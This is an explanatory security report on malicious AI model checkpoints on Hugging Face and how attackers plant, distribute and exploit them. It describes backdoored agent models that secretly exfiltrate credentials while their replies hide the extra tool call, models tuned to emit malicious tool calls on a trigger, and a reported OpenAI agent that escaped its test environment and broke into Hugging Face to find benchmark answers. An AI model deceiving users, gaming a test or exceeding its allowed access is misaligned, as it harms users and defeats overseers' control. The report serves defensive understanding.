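### Malware stored inside the weights

An attacker can also store a program in the weights, where the Safetensors check would not detect it. Wang, Liu and Cui showed this in *EvilModel* (2021). A model typically stores each weight as a four-byte number, and the later bytes affect the value much less than the first. The researchers overwrote the less important bytes with pieces of malware. They fitted 36.9 megabytes of it into a 178-megabyte image-recognition model, whose accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

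Malware hidden in a model's weights does nothing by itself. When a program runs the model, the computer multiplies and adds the weights as numbers and never treats their bytes as instructions. Another program or command has to read the right bytes, put them back in order and run the result. Mir2k's pasted command did this for the program at the end of the GGUF file. A malicious pickle or a Python file could also do it, but an attacker who can use either already has code running on the machine. In that case, hiding the malware in the weights mainly helps get a large program past checks on incoming files. *EvilModel* is evidence about how to get malware onto a machine, but a break-in still requires a way to run it.

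### Weights that change what the model does

Other alterations change the model's output through its weights. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security published an early demonstration called PoisonGPT. Its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. They used ROME, the editing method that Trail of Bits later used for Sleepy Pickle. The researchers then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The altered model's score on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so the test didn't reveal the change. PoisonGPT didn't put anyone's computer at risk, because the model could only produce text.

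Later researchers have tampered with models that drive agents, usually by training in a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a trigger appears. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of clean and poisoned conversations. It behaves normally until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. Then, along with the tool call the user wanted, it makes a second one that sends out the user's credentials, and its reply mentions only the first. An organisation that tested the model before that year would see nothing wrong unless it set the test machine's date forward. The attacker gets credentials rather than a running program, so the theft leads to a break-in only if those credentials open a system the attacker can reach.

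*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) puts data-stealing behavior into the weights of an agent that can run commands. The agent sends the stolen data out through DNS, the system computers use to look up website addresses. The paper disputes the belief that a model in Safetensors format is safe to run, since the format only makes the file safe to load. Like *SilentCall*, the paper tests data theft, but an agent that can run a command to send data out could in principle run one that lets an attacker in.

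An altered template and a backdoor in the weights both depend on the surrounding software accepting the model's tool calls. *Kerkoporta* (2026) trains a coding model to produce a malicious call in a valid format when a trigger appears. Many coding agents now describe their tools in standard ways, such as the Model Context Protocol, so the same call can work in several of them. The training was harder than for a chat model. Poisoned examples alone made the model worse at coding, which users might notice, and a second stage of reinforcement learning was needed to restore its ability while keeping the backdoor. According to the paper, this barrier should fall as open models and agent tools improve. For now, a backdoor in the weights is much harder to make than an altered template, which anyone can produce with a file editor.

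*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes about its own experiments that a valid tool call is only a request, which agent software may reject, ask permission for or carry out, depending on how its operator has configured it. A high rate of well-formed malicious calls therefore shows how the model behaves but is weak evidence that an attacker would get in. Testing that requires following the call through the agent's permissions to its effect on a machine, as the OpenHands demonstration did for the altered template.

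Converting a model can also bring out behaviour that was not visible before. Most people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, which store each weight with less precision to save memory. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but maliciously after conversion to the compressed types used in GGUF files. This is possible because many slightly different full-precision numbers round to the same compressed one. A volunteer who converts such a model would unknowingly publish the malicious version. A company that tests only the original and then runs the compressed copy could miss the malicious behaviour.

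### How much does it matter that someone has to act?

Loading a malicious pickle is enough to run the attacker's code. An altered template or a backdoor needs a person or an agent to take another step, which gives the victim a chance to stop the attack. ThreatRoundup says that loading the November files does nothing by itself. A user who found a stray line of PowerShell suspicious and didn't run it was safe from Mir2k.

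People do paste commands that strangers give them, though. In the same month, the security company JFrog found at least 3,501 pages on Hugging Face promoting fake game cheats, linked to at least 1,559 repositories on GitHub. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the links led to a page telling visitors to paste a command into Windows to install the cheat, and that the command installed a program that stole passwords. The attackers came back in at least three waves, which suggests that enough visitors complied to make it worthwhile, although JFrog counted pages, not victims. Those visitors expected to install something. Mir2k's users saw a command in front of an answer to an unrelated question, so probably fewer of them would have run it. But the template gave the attacker another chance with every reply, whereas a pickle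 file usually runs its code when it is loaded.

Agents are more worrying because they routinely run commands. *SilentCall* describes how users tend to review each tool call at first, then switch to automatic approval after a run of good results and read only the agent's summary. No one then checks a malicious call before it runs. The call may still fail if the model does not follow the hidden instruction or if the operator has not given the agent permission to run it.

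The insurer's exposure therefore depends heavily on what it connects the model to. If the model only sorts letters into categories, a hidden instruction could make it misfile a claim but could not run anything on the server. If the insurer uses the same model in an agent that runs commands on the server without asking for approval, whoever wrote the template can try to run commands with the agent's permissions.

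## How does an attacker alter or replace a checkpoint that others will download?

An attacker who has prepared a malicious checkpoint still has to get people to download it. The easiest way is to publish it under a name that looks familiar. Harder ways involve taking over something people already trust, such as a publisher's account, the model hub, or a company's own store of approved models. The table starts with the methods that depend least on taking over something trusted.

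| What the attacker controls | Access needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A new repository with a familiar-looking name | A free account | Real attacks |
| A repository that the attacker published as harmless and changes later | The account that published it | A real attack in November 2026 |
| An account name that its owner has abandoned | A free account | Demonstrations on two cloud platforms |
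| A publisher's current account | A member's password or write token | A real exposure of stored secrets in 2024 |
| The hub's conversion bot | A free account | A demonstration in 2024 |
| The hub's own systems | A way into the operator's network | A real intrusion in July 2026, with no sign of altered models |
| The victim's own storage | Write access, or a flaw with the same effect | Flaws that cloud companies fixed in 2026 |

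### Lookalike names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, separated by a slash. Two accounts cannot have the same name at the same time, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, but an attacker posing as a well-known lab can choose a similar name. PoisonGPT's makers did this by dropping a letter from "EleutherAI". An attacker can also copy the model's name and invent an official-sounding account, as in the fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer, the fake's instructions differed from the original's only in telling users to run a script.

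Lookalike names mostly fool people who find a model by searching or following a link. The wrong name is visible on the model's page, and a program that already contains the correct name will not download the lookalike.

### A harmless repository that changes later

A publisher can also wait to add the harmful part until people have tested a model and started using it, as Mir2k did with its chat templates in November 2026. The repository keeps its name and download count. The new revision appears in the commit history, but few users read it. Pinning downloads to one revision, as Unit 42 recommends, would have kept users on Mir2k's earlier template but would not have removed the Windows program, which had been in the model file since it was uploaded.

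### Abandoned account names

An attacker can also take over the name of a deleted account. Unit 42 described this in 2025 and called it Model Namespace Reuse. After a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anybody could register the name. The new owner could then create a model with the same name as the old one, and programs that requested the model by name would receive the new owner's files.

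What the victim sees depends on how the old account disappeared. If the insurer's model came from a small lab that deletes its account, the insurer's next download fails with a "not found" error. Someone may investigate, or may just be relieved when the model starts working again a week later because an attacker has recreated it.

Now suppose a larger company buys the lab, and the lab transfers the model to the buyer's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the insurer's code keeps working and nobody edits it. The lab's administrators then delete the old account. The redirect lasts until an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name. The insurer's requests then go to the attacker's model, and the insurer never gets an error.

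Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers pick a model from a catalogue and run it on the company's machines. Both catalogues offered Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On Vertex AI, some of these still had a green mark, meaning Google had verified that customers could deploy them. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers.

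The code ran on both platforms when the researchers deployed the models. On Vertex AI, it gave them access to a dedicated container with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure, it gave them the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. Unit 42 calls this an initial access point into the customer's environment. The researchers then removed the code from their models.

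Google's green mark gave no protection because it stayed with the model's name when the files changed. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors are no longer on Hugging Face and blocks their deployment. The scan protects customers who use Google's catalogue, but not programs that fetch the model directly from Hugging Face.

Unit 42 searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects, several of them well known, that referred to models whose account names anyone could claim. Some of the references were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a reviewer might not look. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, also offered several of these models, so a company could receive an attacker's version without using Hugging Face.

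All of Unit 42's cases were its own demonstrations. Requesting a checkpoint by its full commit identifier prevents the swap, because Git computes the identifier from the files and their history. A recreated repository either contains the original revision unchanged or lacks it, in which case the download fails.

### Leaked write tokens

An attacker can use a stolen token to get into an account that its owner still runs. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Developers put tokens in scripts and automated jobs, and the tokens leak when somebody publishes a script without removing them or when an intruder gets into a service that stores them. If the token allows writing, the attacker can upload a new revision to the genuine repository.

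People who download the model then see the right account, the right model name, and a new entry in the history that looks like any other update. The publisher's staff are best placed to notice the tampering, since they know which changes they made.

Hugging Face faced this risk in 2024, when it detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting small applications, where users also store tokens and other secrets. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company then abolished organisation-wide tokens, which made actions easier to trace, and improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens.

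The company also planned to retire its older "classic" read and write tokens once newer fine-grained ones could do everything the old ones did. The owner of a fine-grained token can limit it to selected repositories, so a thief who steals one limited to a test project cannot use it to change the organisation's most popular model.

### The conversion bot

Hugging Face built a conversion service to move users away from pickle, but the service gave attackers a possible way to reach many publishers at once. Any user could enter the name of a public repository, including someone else's, and the service would convert the PyTorch file there to Safetensors. An official account called SFconvertbot then sent the new file to the repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

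To convert a pickle file to safetensors, Hugging Face's conversion service first had to load it, which ran any code inside. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the company's researchers exploited this in 2024. They first tested a copy of the service on their own machines, using a harmless image-recognition model to which they had added code. The service rejected the model because the converted file's size differed from the original's by more than 1%. But the service loaded the model before comparing the sizes, so the added code could disable the comparison. With that change, the model also got through Hugging Face's live service, and the service's bot opened a pull request.

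The researchers confirmed that code in the live service could contact an outside server. They also saw from the service's source code that any code running there could access the bot's token. HiddenLayer did not take the token, but anyone who did could have sent pull requests in the bot's name to any public repository.

One malicious upload might also have affected people who used the service later. The researchers tested this in their own Space, which imitated the service, and found that their altered code was still running after they refreshed the page. If the real service behaved the same way, an attacker could have altered every model converted afterwards and stolen the tokens of people who converted private repositories.

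The repository's owner would have seen an official account offering a safer version of the model. Most owners would probably accept it, and nobody can check a file of weights by reading it. Users would then have found a Safetensors file in the genuine repository, possibly with a backdoor in its weights.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. The only pull request that one Google image model had accepted came from the bot, and users had downloaded that model 3,836,972 times in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with the model. It warned Hugging Face before publishing so that Hugging Face could shut down the service or add safeguards.

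### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

An intruder in the hub operator's systems would not need a bot or a publisher's token to alter a checkpoint. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traced the entry to a malicious dataset that ran code on a dataset-processing machine. The intruder then took cloud and cluster credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters.

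The intruder was an AI agent, but Hugging Face did not yet know whose. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym and had made them less likely to refuse such work for the test. The models broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then searched for the benchmark's solutions and guessed that Hugging Face might store them.

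According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agent entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off its access on 13 July. Hugging Face's controls denied 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agent still read one secret that held 136 keys.

Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. During the response, the company had recovered logs from an outside server that the agent used as its base. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators matched about 17,600 of the agent's actions against the platform's own records. The only customer content they found that the agent had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

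The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agent had also gained write access to some of Hugging Face's internal source code, which could have let it change software that other people install. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reviewed the code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its automated build steps. Its published container images and software packages also matched their expected digests.

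That is good evidence for the images and packages, because Hugging Face had a record of what each file should be. The company was less specific about models, reporting in its disclosure "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". The summaries of its later reconstruction mention no comparison of digests across the public models. This would be harder because users upload the models, and Hugging Face may have no separate record of what each publisher intended to upload.

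The agent's purpose is another reason to think that the models were untouched. Hugging Face believes the agent was only trying to cheat on its test, and altering a model would not have helped with that. But an intruder who wanted to poison a popular model would have spent those two days differently, and Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether the stolen credentials could have changed model files.

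Most of the published evidence comes from the two companies involved. Both brought in outside specialists, and OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Dubach found no published results from that assessment by 16 August.

The insurer could have checked its model without relying on either company. If it had recorded the file's digest when it approved the model in June, it could have downloaded the file again after the intrusion, computed the new copy's digest and compared the two. A match would mean the file had not changed since June. The digest shown on the model's web page is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace a file in the hub's storage may also be able to change the page.

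The lab that trained the model could also compare the hub's copy with its own pre-upload files. A user who first downloaded the model after the intrusion has no earlier digest and would have to get one from the publisher or from someone who downloaded the file before July.

Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This guards against an attacker later using a token stolen during the intrusion to upload a new revision in the ordinary way.

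### The victim's own storage

An attacker may not need to touch the hub if the victim keeps its own copy of the model, for example in a cache, an internal registry or a storage bucket (a named folder in a cloud service). Staff trust that copy most because somebody has already approved it, and they may never check it again. If the attacker replaces the file, the people who load it still see the usual name in the usual place.

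In 2026, researchers found flaws in Google's cloud software that let attackers alter or replace a checkpoint without any access to the victim's account. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the Python package that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If the developer did not name a storage bucket, the package used a default name that an outsider could predict. No two Google Cloud customers can use the same bucket name, so an attacker could create a bucket with that name first, in their own account. The package did not check who owned the bucket and sent the victim's model there.

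The attacker could then replace the model, and Vertex AI would run the attacker's code when it loaded the replacement to serve the victim's users. The developer would have had little reason to be suspicious, since they had uploaded their own model. Recording the commit identifier on Hugging Face would not have helped, because the swap would have happened after the model left the developer's machine.

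Google fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News (2026) advises developers to install version 1.148.0 or later and to name a bucket that they control. The old package may be in notebooks, training jobs and live services, and each copy needs the update. The Hacker News reported no attacks that used the flaw, which was the second of its kind in Vertex AI that year. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, the earlier flaw also relied on predictable bucket names and let an attacker without an account on the victim's system steal models, poison them and run code.

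A flaw in Amazon's SageMaker, a service for training and running models, weakened its check for replaced models. SageMaker's Python package computed a code from each stored model and a secret key, then recomputed it later to see whether the model had changed. Without the key, an attacker who replaced the model could not produce a matching code. But the package stored the key as readable text, and SageMaker included it in its replies to requests for information about a model.

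Debian's *CVE-2026-8596* lists two permissions the attacker needed: one to make those information requests and one to write to the model's storage location. An employee, or someone using a stolen work account, might easily have both. The attacker could then replace the model and produce a valid verification code for the replacement, and the machine serving the model would run the attacker's code.

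Amazon disclosed this flaw and another in the same checking system on 14 May 2026, in AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026). Customers had to install the fixed package and also rebuild any models built with the old one, because those models still had exposed keys. In September, Amazon disclosed a similar mistake affecting stored Python functions instead of models, in AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026).

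The insurer's check on stored models depends on how well its key is protected. If staff who can write to the model store can also read the key, the check will catch accidental damage but not tampering by a dishonest employee.

### Has anyone altered a well-known publisher's checkpoint?

Unit 42, HiddenLayer and Hugging Face report no confirmed case in which an outsider altered the genuine checkpoint of a well-known publisher. The attackers behind the November campaigns and the fake Privacy Filter created their own repositories, which required no stolen credentials and cost almost nothing.

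The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it may seem that no one has tampered with models on the hub. Unit 42 and HiddenLayer set out to show that these attacks were possible, and neither searched the hub's existing models for signs of tampering on any scale. Code added to a pickle file would be fairly easy to find afterwards, but a small change to the weights would not. HiddenLayer asked whether someone had abused the conversion service before its researchers tried.

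Publishers who accepted one of the conversion bot's files can check whether it was altered by comparing its weights with those in the original pickle file. Conversion to Safetensors changes only the format, so the weights should be the same.

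## What can an attacker reach once a malicious checkpoint has been loaded?

The attacker's code runs with the same rights as the program that loads the checkpoint, so what it can reach depends on the machine and the account. If a data scientist at the insurer loads a malicious checkpoint in a notebook on a laptop, the code can read every file the data scientist can read and connect to every system the laptop can connect to. It cannot read a colleague's private files on the same laptop unless the data scientist has administrator rights or the code exploits another flaw.

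An attacker with the rights of one process can reach many other systems, because most systems accept a password, token or key from anyone who presents it. Even an attacker who can only read files on one machine may find secrets there that work on ten others. Copying those secrets is called credential theft, and the attacker can then use them to move to other machines. The attacker may also want persistence, which is access that survives a restart.

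The table compares what is normally in reach on three kinds of host, though companies vary a good deal.

| | Developer's laptop | Automated build or evaluation job | Shared inference server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Saved passwords, browser sessions, keys for remote machines, cloud and hub tokens | Tokens for fetching code and publishing results | Cluster tokens, the machine's cloud identity, database passwords |
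| Stored data | Documents, source code, samples of customer data | Source code, test data, models awaiting approval | Models, users' questions and the answers |
| Network connections | The office network and any site where the developer is signed in | Code hosting, package and model registries | Model storage, databases, other machines in the cluster |
| Usual life of the loading process | Until the developer closes it | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months |
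| Where one load can lead | The developer's other accounts | Everyone who installs what the job publishes | Other teams' or customers' models and data |

### A developer's laptop

The fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter gave attackers this kind of access to Windows machines in May 2026. The attack began with a script that users ran themselves, but a malicious pickle could have started the same program with the same rights.

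The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the script fetched another script, which triggered the Windows prompt for permission to let a program make changes to the computer. A user who agreed gave the attacker administrator rights, which the original process did not have. The attacker's script then set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain files and ran a program that took screenshots and copied data from browsers, the chat service Discord, cryptocurrency wallets and the file-transfer program FileZilla.

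According to HiddenLayer, the attackers used a scheduled task only to start that program once with the highest Windows rights. The task was gone before any restart, so the program did not persist. The attackers had little reason to keep access to the computer, since stolen passwords can be used from anywhere.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer advised victims to wipe the machine before signing in to anything from it, and to replace every credential it held, including cloud tokens and SSH keys, which are files that let a user sign in to remote machines. Wiping the machine removes the malware but does not cancel credentials the attacker has already copied. Browser sessions need replacing even if the user never saved the password, because the browser stores a session cookie, a small file that shows a website the user has already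 signed in. An attacker who copies it may be able to skip both the password and the second sign-in step.

The ollie trojan from the November GGUF campaign persists on the infected machine. It also reads the clipboard and takes screenshots, according to the Russian-language article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). An attacker with lasting access can wait for the user to type a password that the browser never saved.

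The insurer's data scientist may be able to open the claims database and write to the internal model registry. An attacker with that person's credentials could replace an approved model, and the next server to load it would run the attacker's code under a different account, with access to different secrets.

### An automated build or evaluation job

The insurer might also have a job that fetches each candidate model, runs it on a few hundred old letters and records its accuracy. The job would usually run in a container that the company deletes afterwards, so an attacker would find no browser and have little time. But the job needs some secrets, which operators commonly supply as environment variables. These are named values that a program receives when it starts, and any code in the process can read them.

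How much the attacker gains depends on which credentials the testing job holds. The job only needs permission to read a model to measure its accuracy. If the operator reuses a token from the job that publishes approved models, a malicious checkpoint can use that token to publish models during testing.

In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that a build system at Hugging Face had more access than it needed. They were testing Spaces, where customers supply a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container. Commands in the finished container could reach very little, but the build ran its commands on a machine connected to an internal container registry, which also stored other customers' images. The researchers could have downloaded or overwritten every image there.

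Wiz's researchers used a Dockerfile, not a checkpoint, but a build job that loads a checkpoint to test it lets the attacker's code use any connection the job has. An attacker who overwrote a container image in a registry could also keep running code after the job ended, because the altered image runs whenever somebody starts it. Wiz recommended that companies require a sign-in even for internal registries.

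The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also started on an automated worker that processed datasets. According to the security software company Elastic, a file in HDF5, the format involved in the Keras flaw, first made the worker reveal local files, including its source code and the secrets in its environment. A malicious template then ran code on the worker. From there, the agent got access to the machine underneath the container, and through it later reached credentials and clusters. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that companies give dataset pipelines and build jobs almost no security scrutiny. That is one vendor's opinion, but a company that checks its public website closely may well overlook a nightly job.

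Many of these jobs run on Linux, and some attackers target it. *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran a Linux program when a user loaded them. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model. The program connected to a server running VShell, a remote-control tool that lets an attacker run commands and transfer files. It connected through Cloudflare Tunnel, a legitimate service that hid the server's real address. In a short evaluation job, the attacker would lose control when the company deleted the container, but the same program could run for months on an inference server.

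### A shared inference server

An inference server loads a model once and then answers requests in the same process, so the attacker's code can read the questions and answers without stealing any credentials. At the insurer, these would include customers' letters. Some attackers also use the server's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

A malicious checkpoint puts more people at risk when a provider runs one service for many customers. Wiz tested this on Hugging Face's Inference API, which let people try models on Hugging Face's own machines. The researchers copied GPT-2, altered the copy so that loading it would give them remote control, and uploaded it as a private model. When they sent it a request, the service loaded the model and their code ran. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but the service would still run labelled files because so many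 ordinary models used the pickle format.

The researchers also altered the code that handled the model's answers so that the model ran a command when a message contained a keyword they had chosen. It still replied normally to ordinary questions, so a customer would have seen nothing odd.

The researchers' container was part of a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines called nodes. A machine in Amazon's cloud can request its own credentials from a service at an internal address, and in this cluster, a container could request them too. Those credentials let the researchers act as the node, but to sign in to the cluster they needed its name. Their guesses failed, but the node's credentials also let them list machines, and a label on the machines contained the name. Once signed in, they could see the other containers and read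 secrets that would help them move further.

Wiz's accounts differ on how far the researchers went. The full report says that the secrets could have let an attacker reach other customers' models, and that the researchers proved movement within the cluster was possible. A shorter summary from Wiz says they did reach other customers' models, applications and datasets. The steps described in the full report support only the more cautious claim. The researchers needed no new flaw in Kubernetes or Amazon's software. Wiz calls the container's access to the node's credentials a fairly common misconfiguration, so other providers probably had it too.

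Wiz recommended an Amazon setting that stops containers from reaching the credentials service. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues and strengthened the separation around the areas where models run. It also adopted Wiz's products for finding vulnerabilities and checking its cloud settings, which gave both companies a commercial interest in a good outcome. Hugging Face considered banning pickle files but kept them, with scanning and warnings, and said it might drop support later.

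### The ARTEX models of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 an AI agent uploaded a malicious checkpoint to Hugging Face and, while testing it, exposed its operator's secrets. JFrog found the campaign, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent was working inside ARTEX, an open-source platform that uses language models to automate intrusions.

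The FBI had issued a warning about ARTEX eleven days earlier. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that attackers had used it since at least August, and that in some intrusions they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its users connect one from an outside provider.

The agent named its repository llama-3.2-1b-tuned, after a small model from Meta's Llama family, but filled it with credential-stealing code instead of real weights. The code could start through Python files referenced in the configuration file, through either of two pickle files, or through a chat template written to escape the template engine's restrictions. Current versions of PyTorch and the Transformers library would have protected users from the pickles and the template, and the Python files would run only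 if the user turned on `trust_remote_code`. However, some inference servers process templates without the restrictions.

Once running, the code read the environment variables of its own process and of the container's first process. Even if an operator removes secrets before starting the process that loads a model, the first process can still have them. The code also listed the machine's disks, network routes and graphics processors, and took the token that Kubernetes gives a container for communicating with the cluster. Depending on the cluster's settings, such a token may permit almost nothing or may let an attacker read the secrets of other containers.

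The code then uploaded what it had collected to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a write token stored in the malicious files. Model servers often need to connect to Hugging Face, so a firewall that filters connections only by destination would have let the stolen data out. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

Fourteen seconds after the agent published the model, the code ran on the machine that had created it. The agent was running its own test in an environment that held working credentials, including an OpenAI key and a database password, and the code posted them to Hugging Face. The operator had let the code run where it could read live secrets, which is the mistake the attack needed its victims to make. The posted data also contained the agent's task list and showed that it was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller.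 The same agent was running a phishing server and a set of relays that passed traffic through home internet connections.

The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader handled them. Five hours after the first model, the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. It had no weights and no pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. The missing weights would not have protected a user who had allowed repository code, because the library runs that code before it reads any weights.

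The new version searched for a particular folder of models, the Hugging Face cache, and the connection settings for a messaging system and two kinds of database. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent was probably targeting one specific model-serving platform. If the settings included passwords, an attacker could have used them to get into the databases directly from the model server.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from a real victim in the places where the code was supposed to leave it. That absence is better evidence than usual because the code sent its results to Hugging Face, where researchers could look, rather than to a private server. Nobody has publicly identified the person directing the agent.

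ARTEX is still easy to get. Its developer withdrew it from GitHub on 8 October, but other people keep sharing copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The researchers counted internet addresses, so the number of people using the platform could be quite different.

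## Which attacks have been documented, and how common are they?

In each of the main cases that security researchers have documented, the attacker published a new repository rather than altering a genuine checkpoint. Most of the malicious models found in 2024 and early 2025 look like experiments. By 2026 criminals were using fake models to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. It is hard to say how common such models are, because published searches of Hugging Face put the share anywhere from one in about 930 to one in about 655,000. The results differ mostly because the searches examined different files and counted different things.

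### The models JFrog found in 2024

In early 2024 JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. According to *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the company was scanning every new model several times a day. Most of the malicious models were PyTorch files, followed by Keras models.

One PyTorch model, goober2, came from a new user called baller423. Loading it started a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The connection went to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, so JFrog suspected that a researcher had made the model. The same code soon appeared with other addresses in models from an account called star23, one of which had a warning on its page not to download it.

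To find out what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake secrets and the programs a data scientist would normally use, and connected it to the attacker's server. Nobody sent a command, and the connection closed after a day.

The evidence of victims is weak. Users reported that another star23 model was dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog takes the reports as a sign that those users were victims, but people can also spot malicious code without loading a pickle file, by listing its instructions or noticing Hugging Face's warning label.

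The figure of 100 also needs care, because JFrog's report says that most of the "malicious" code came from researchers and bug bounty hunters, who look for security flaws in return for rewards. JFrog says that it excluded false positives and counted only models with real, harmful code, but one of those models just opened the calculator on a Mac. In March 2024, JFrog's researchers told the news site Ars Technica that they considered 10 of the models "truly malicious", according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Ten is the better figure for how many of these models could have hurt the people who loaded them.

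### The nullifAI models

The security company ReversingLabs described two more malicious repositories in February 2025 and called the technique behind them nullifAI. Both held PyTorch files with a reverse shell that connected to a fixed address. One was named glockr1/ballr7, which resembles the "baller" names from the year before, but ReversingLabs does not connect the two.

PyTorch's default loading function could not open these files because they did not use the compression that PyTorch expects. To run the attacker's code, a user would have had to unpack a file and load the pickle inside. The code was at the start of the pickle and the rest was damaged, so the code would have run before the user saw an error message.

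ReversingLabs judged that the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack. Neither repository imitated a well-known model, so few people would have had a reason to download either. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the models. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner. ReversingLabs reports no victims.

### The backdoors Rapid7 analysed

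Tiny PyTorch files from a single Hugging Face account installed the VShell remote-control tool on Linux machines. Rapid7's analysis, last updated in July 2026, lists four of them, including `ws.pth` and `kcp.pth`. Loading one was enough to run the attacker's program. At least one file downloaded the program from the same Hugging Face repository, and others downloaded it from a server the attacker controlled. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files.

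It is unclear who was supposed to load the files. Nobody looking for a language model would choose `ws.pth`, and the attacker doesn't seem to have tried to make the files look useful. Perhaps the attacker had another way to make a victim's server load a chosen file, and kept the files on Hugging Face because company firewalls often allow connections to it. Rapid7 does not offer this explanation or name any victims.

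The use of VShell does not identify the attacker. Rapid7 notes that UNC5174, a group that researchers suspect of working for the Chinese state, has used it. The developer has removed the source code from GitHub, but copies and modified versions still circulate, so many other people could have used VShell.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May HiddenLayer found a fake version in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. By then the repository was at the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

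People were infected by following the repository's instructions, not by loading the model. The instructions were to start a batch file on Windows or a Python script on Linux or a Mac. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing website. The attacker could therefore change the command at any time without touching the repository. The next step worked only on Windows, where it led to the password-stealing program described in the previous section. On other systems it failed without showing an error.

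Hugging Face displayed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, and the likes are the clearest evidence. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only 10 fit neither pattern. The downloads are also suspicious because they averaged more than 13,000 an hour, over twice the average rate of a popular Google image model that users downloaded 3.8 million times in a month in 2024.

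The attacker had apparently been active for almost two weeks. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April by another account, anthfu. Several had names referring to well-known model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Some of the accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu.

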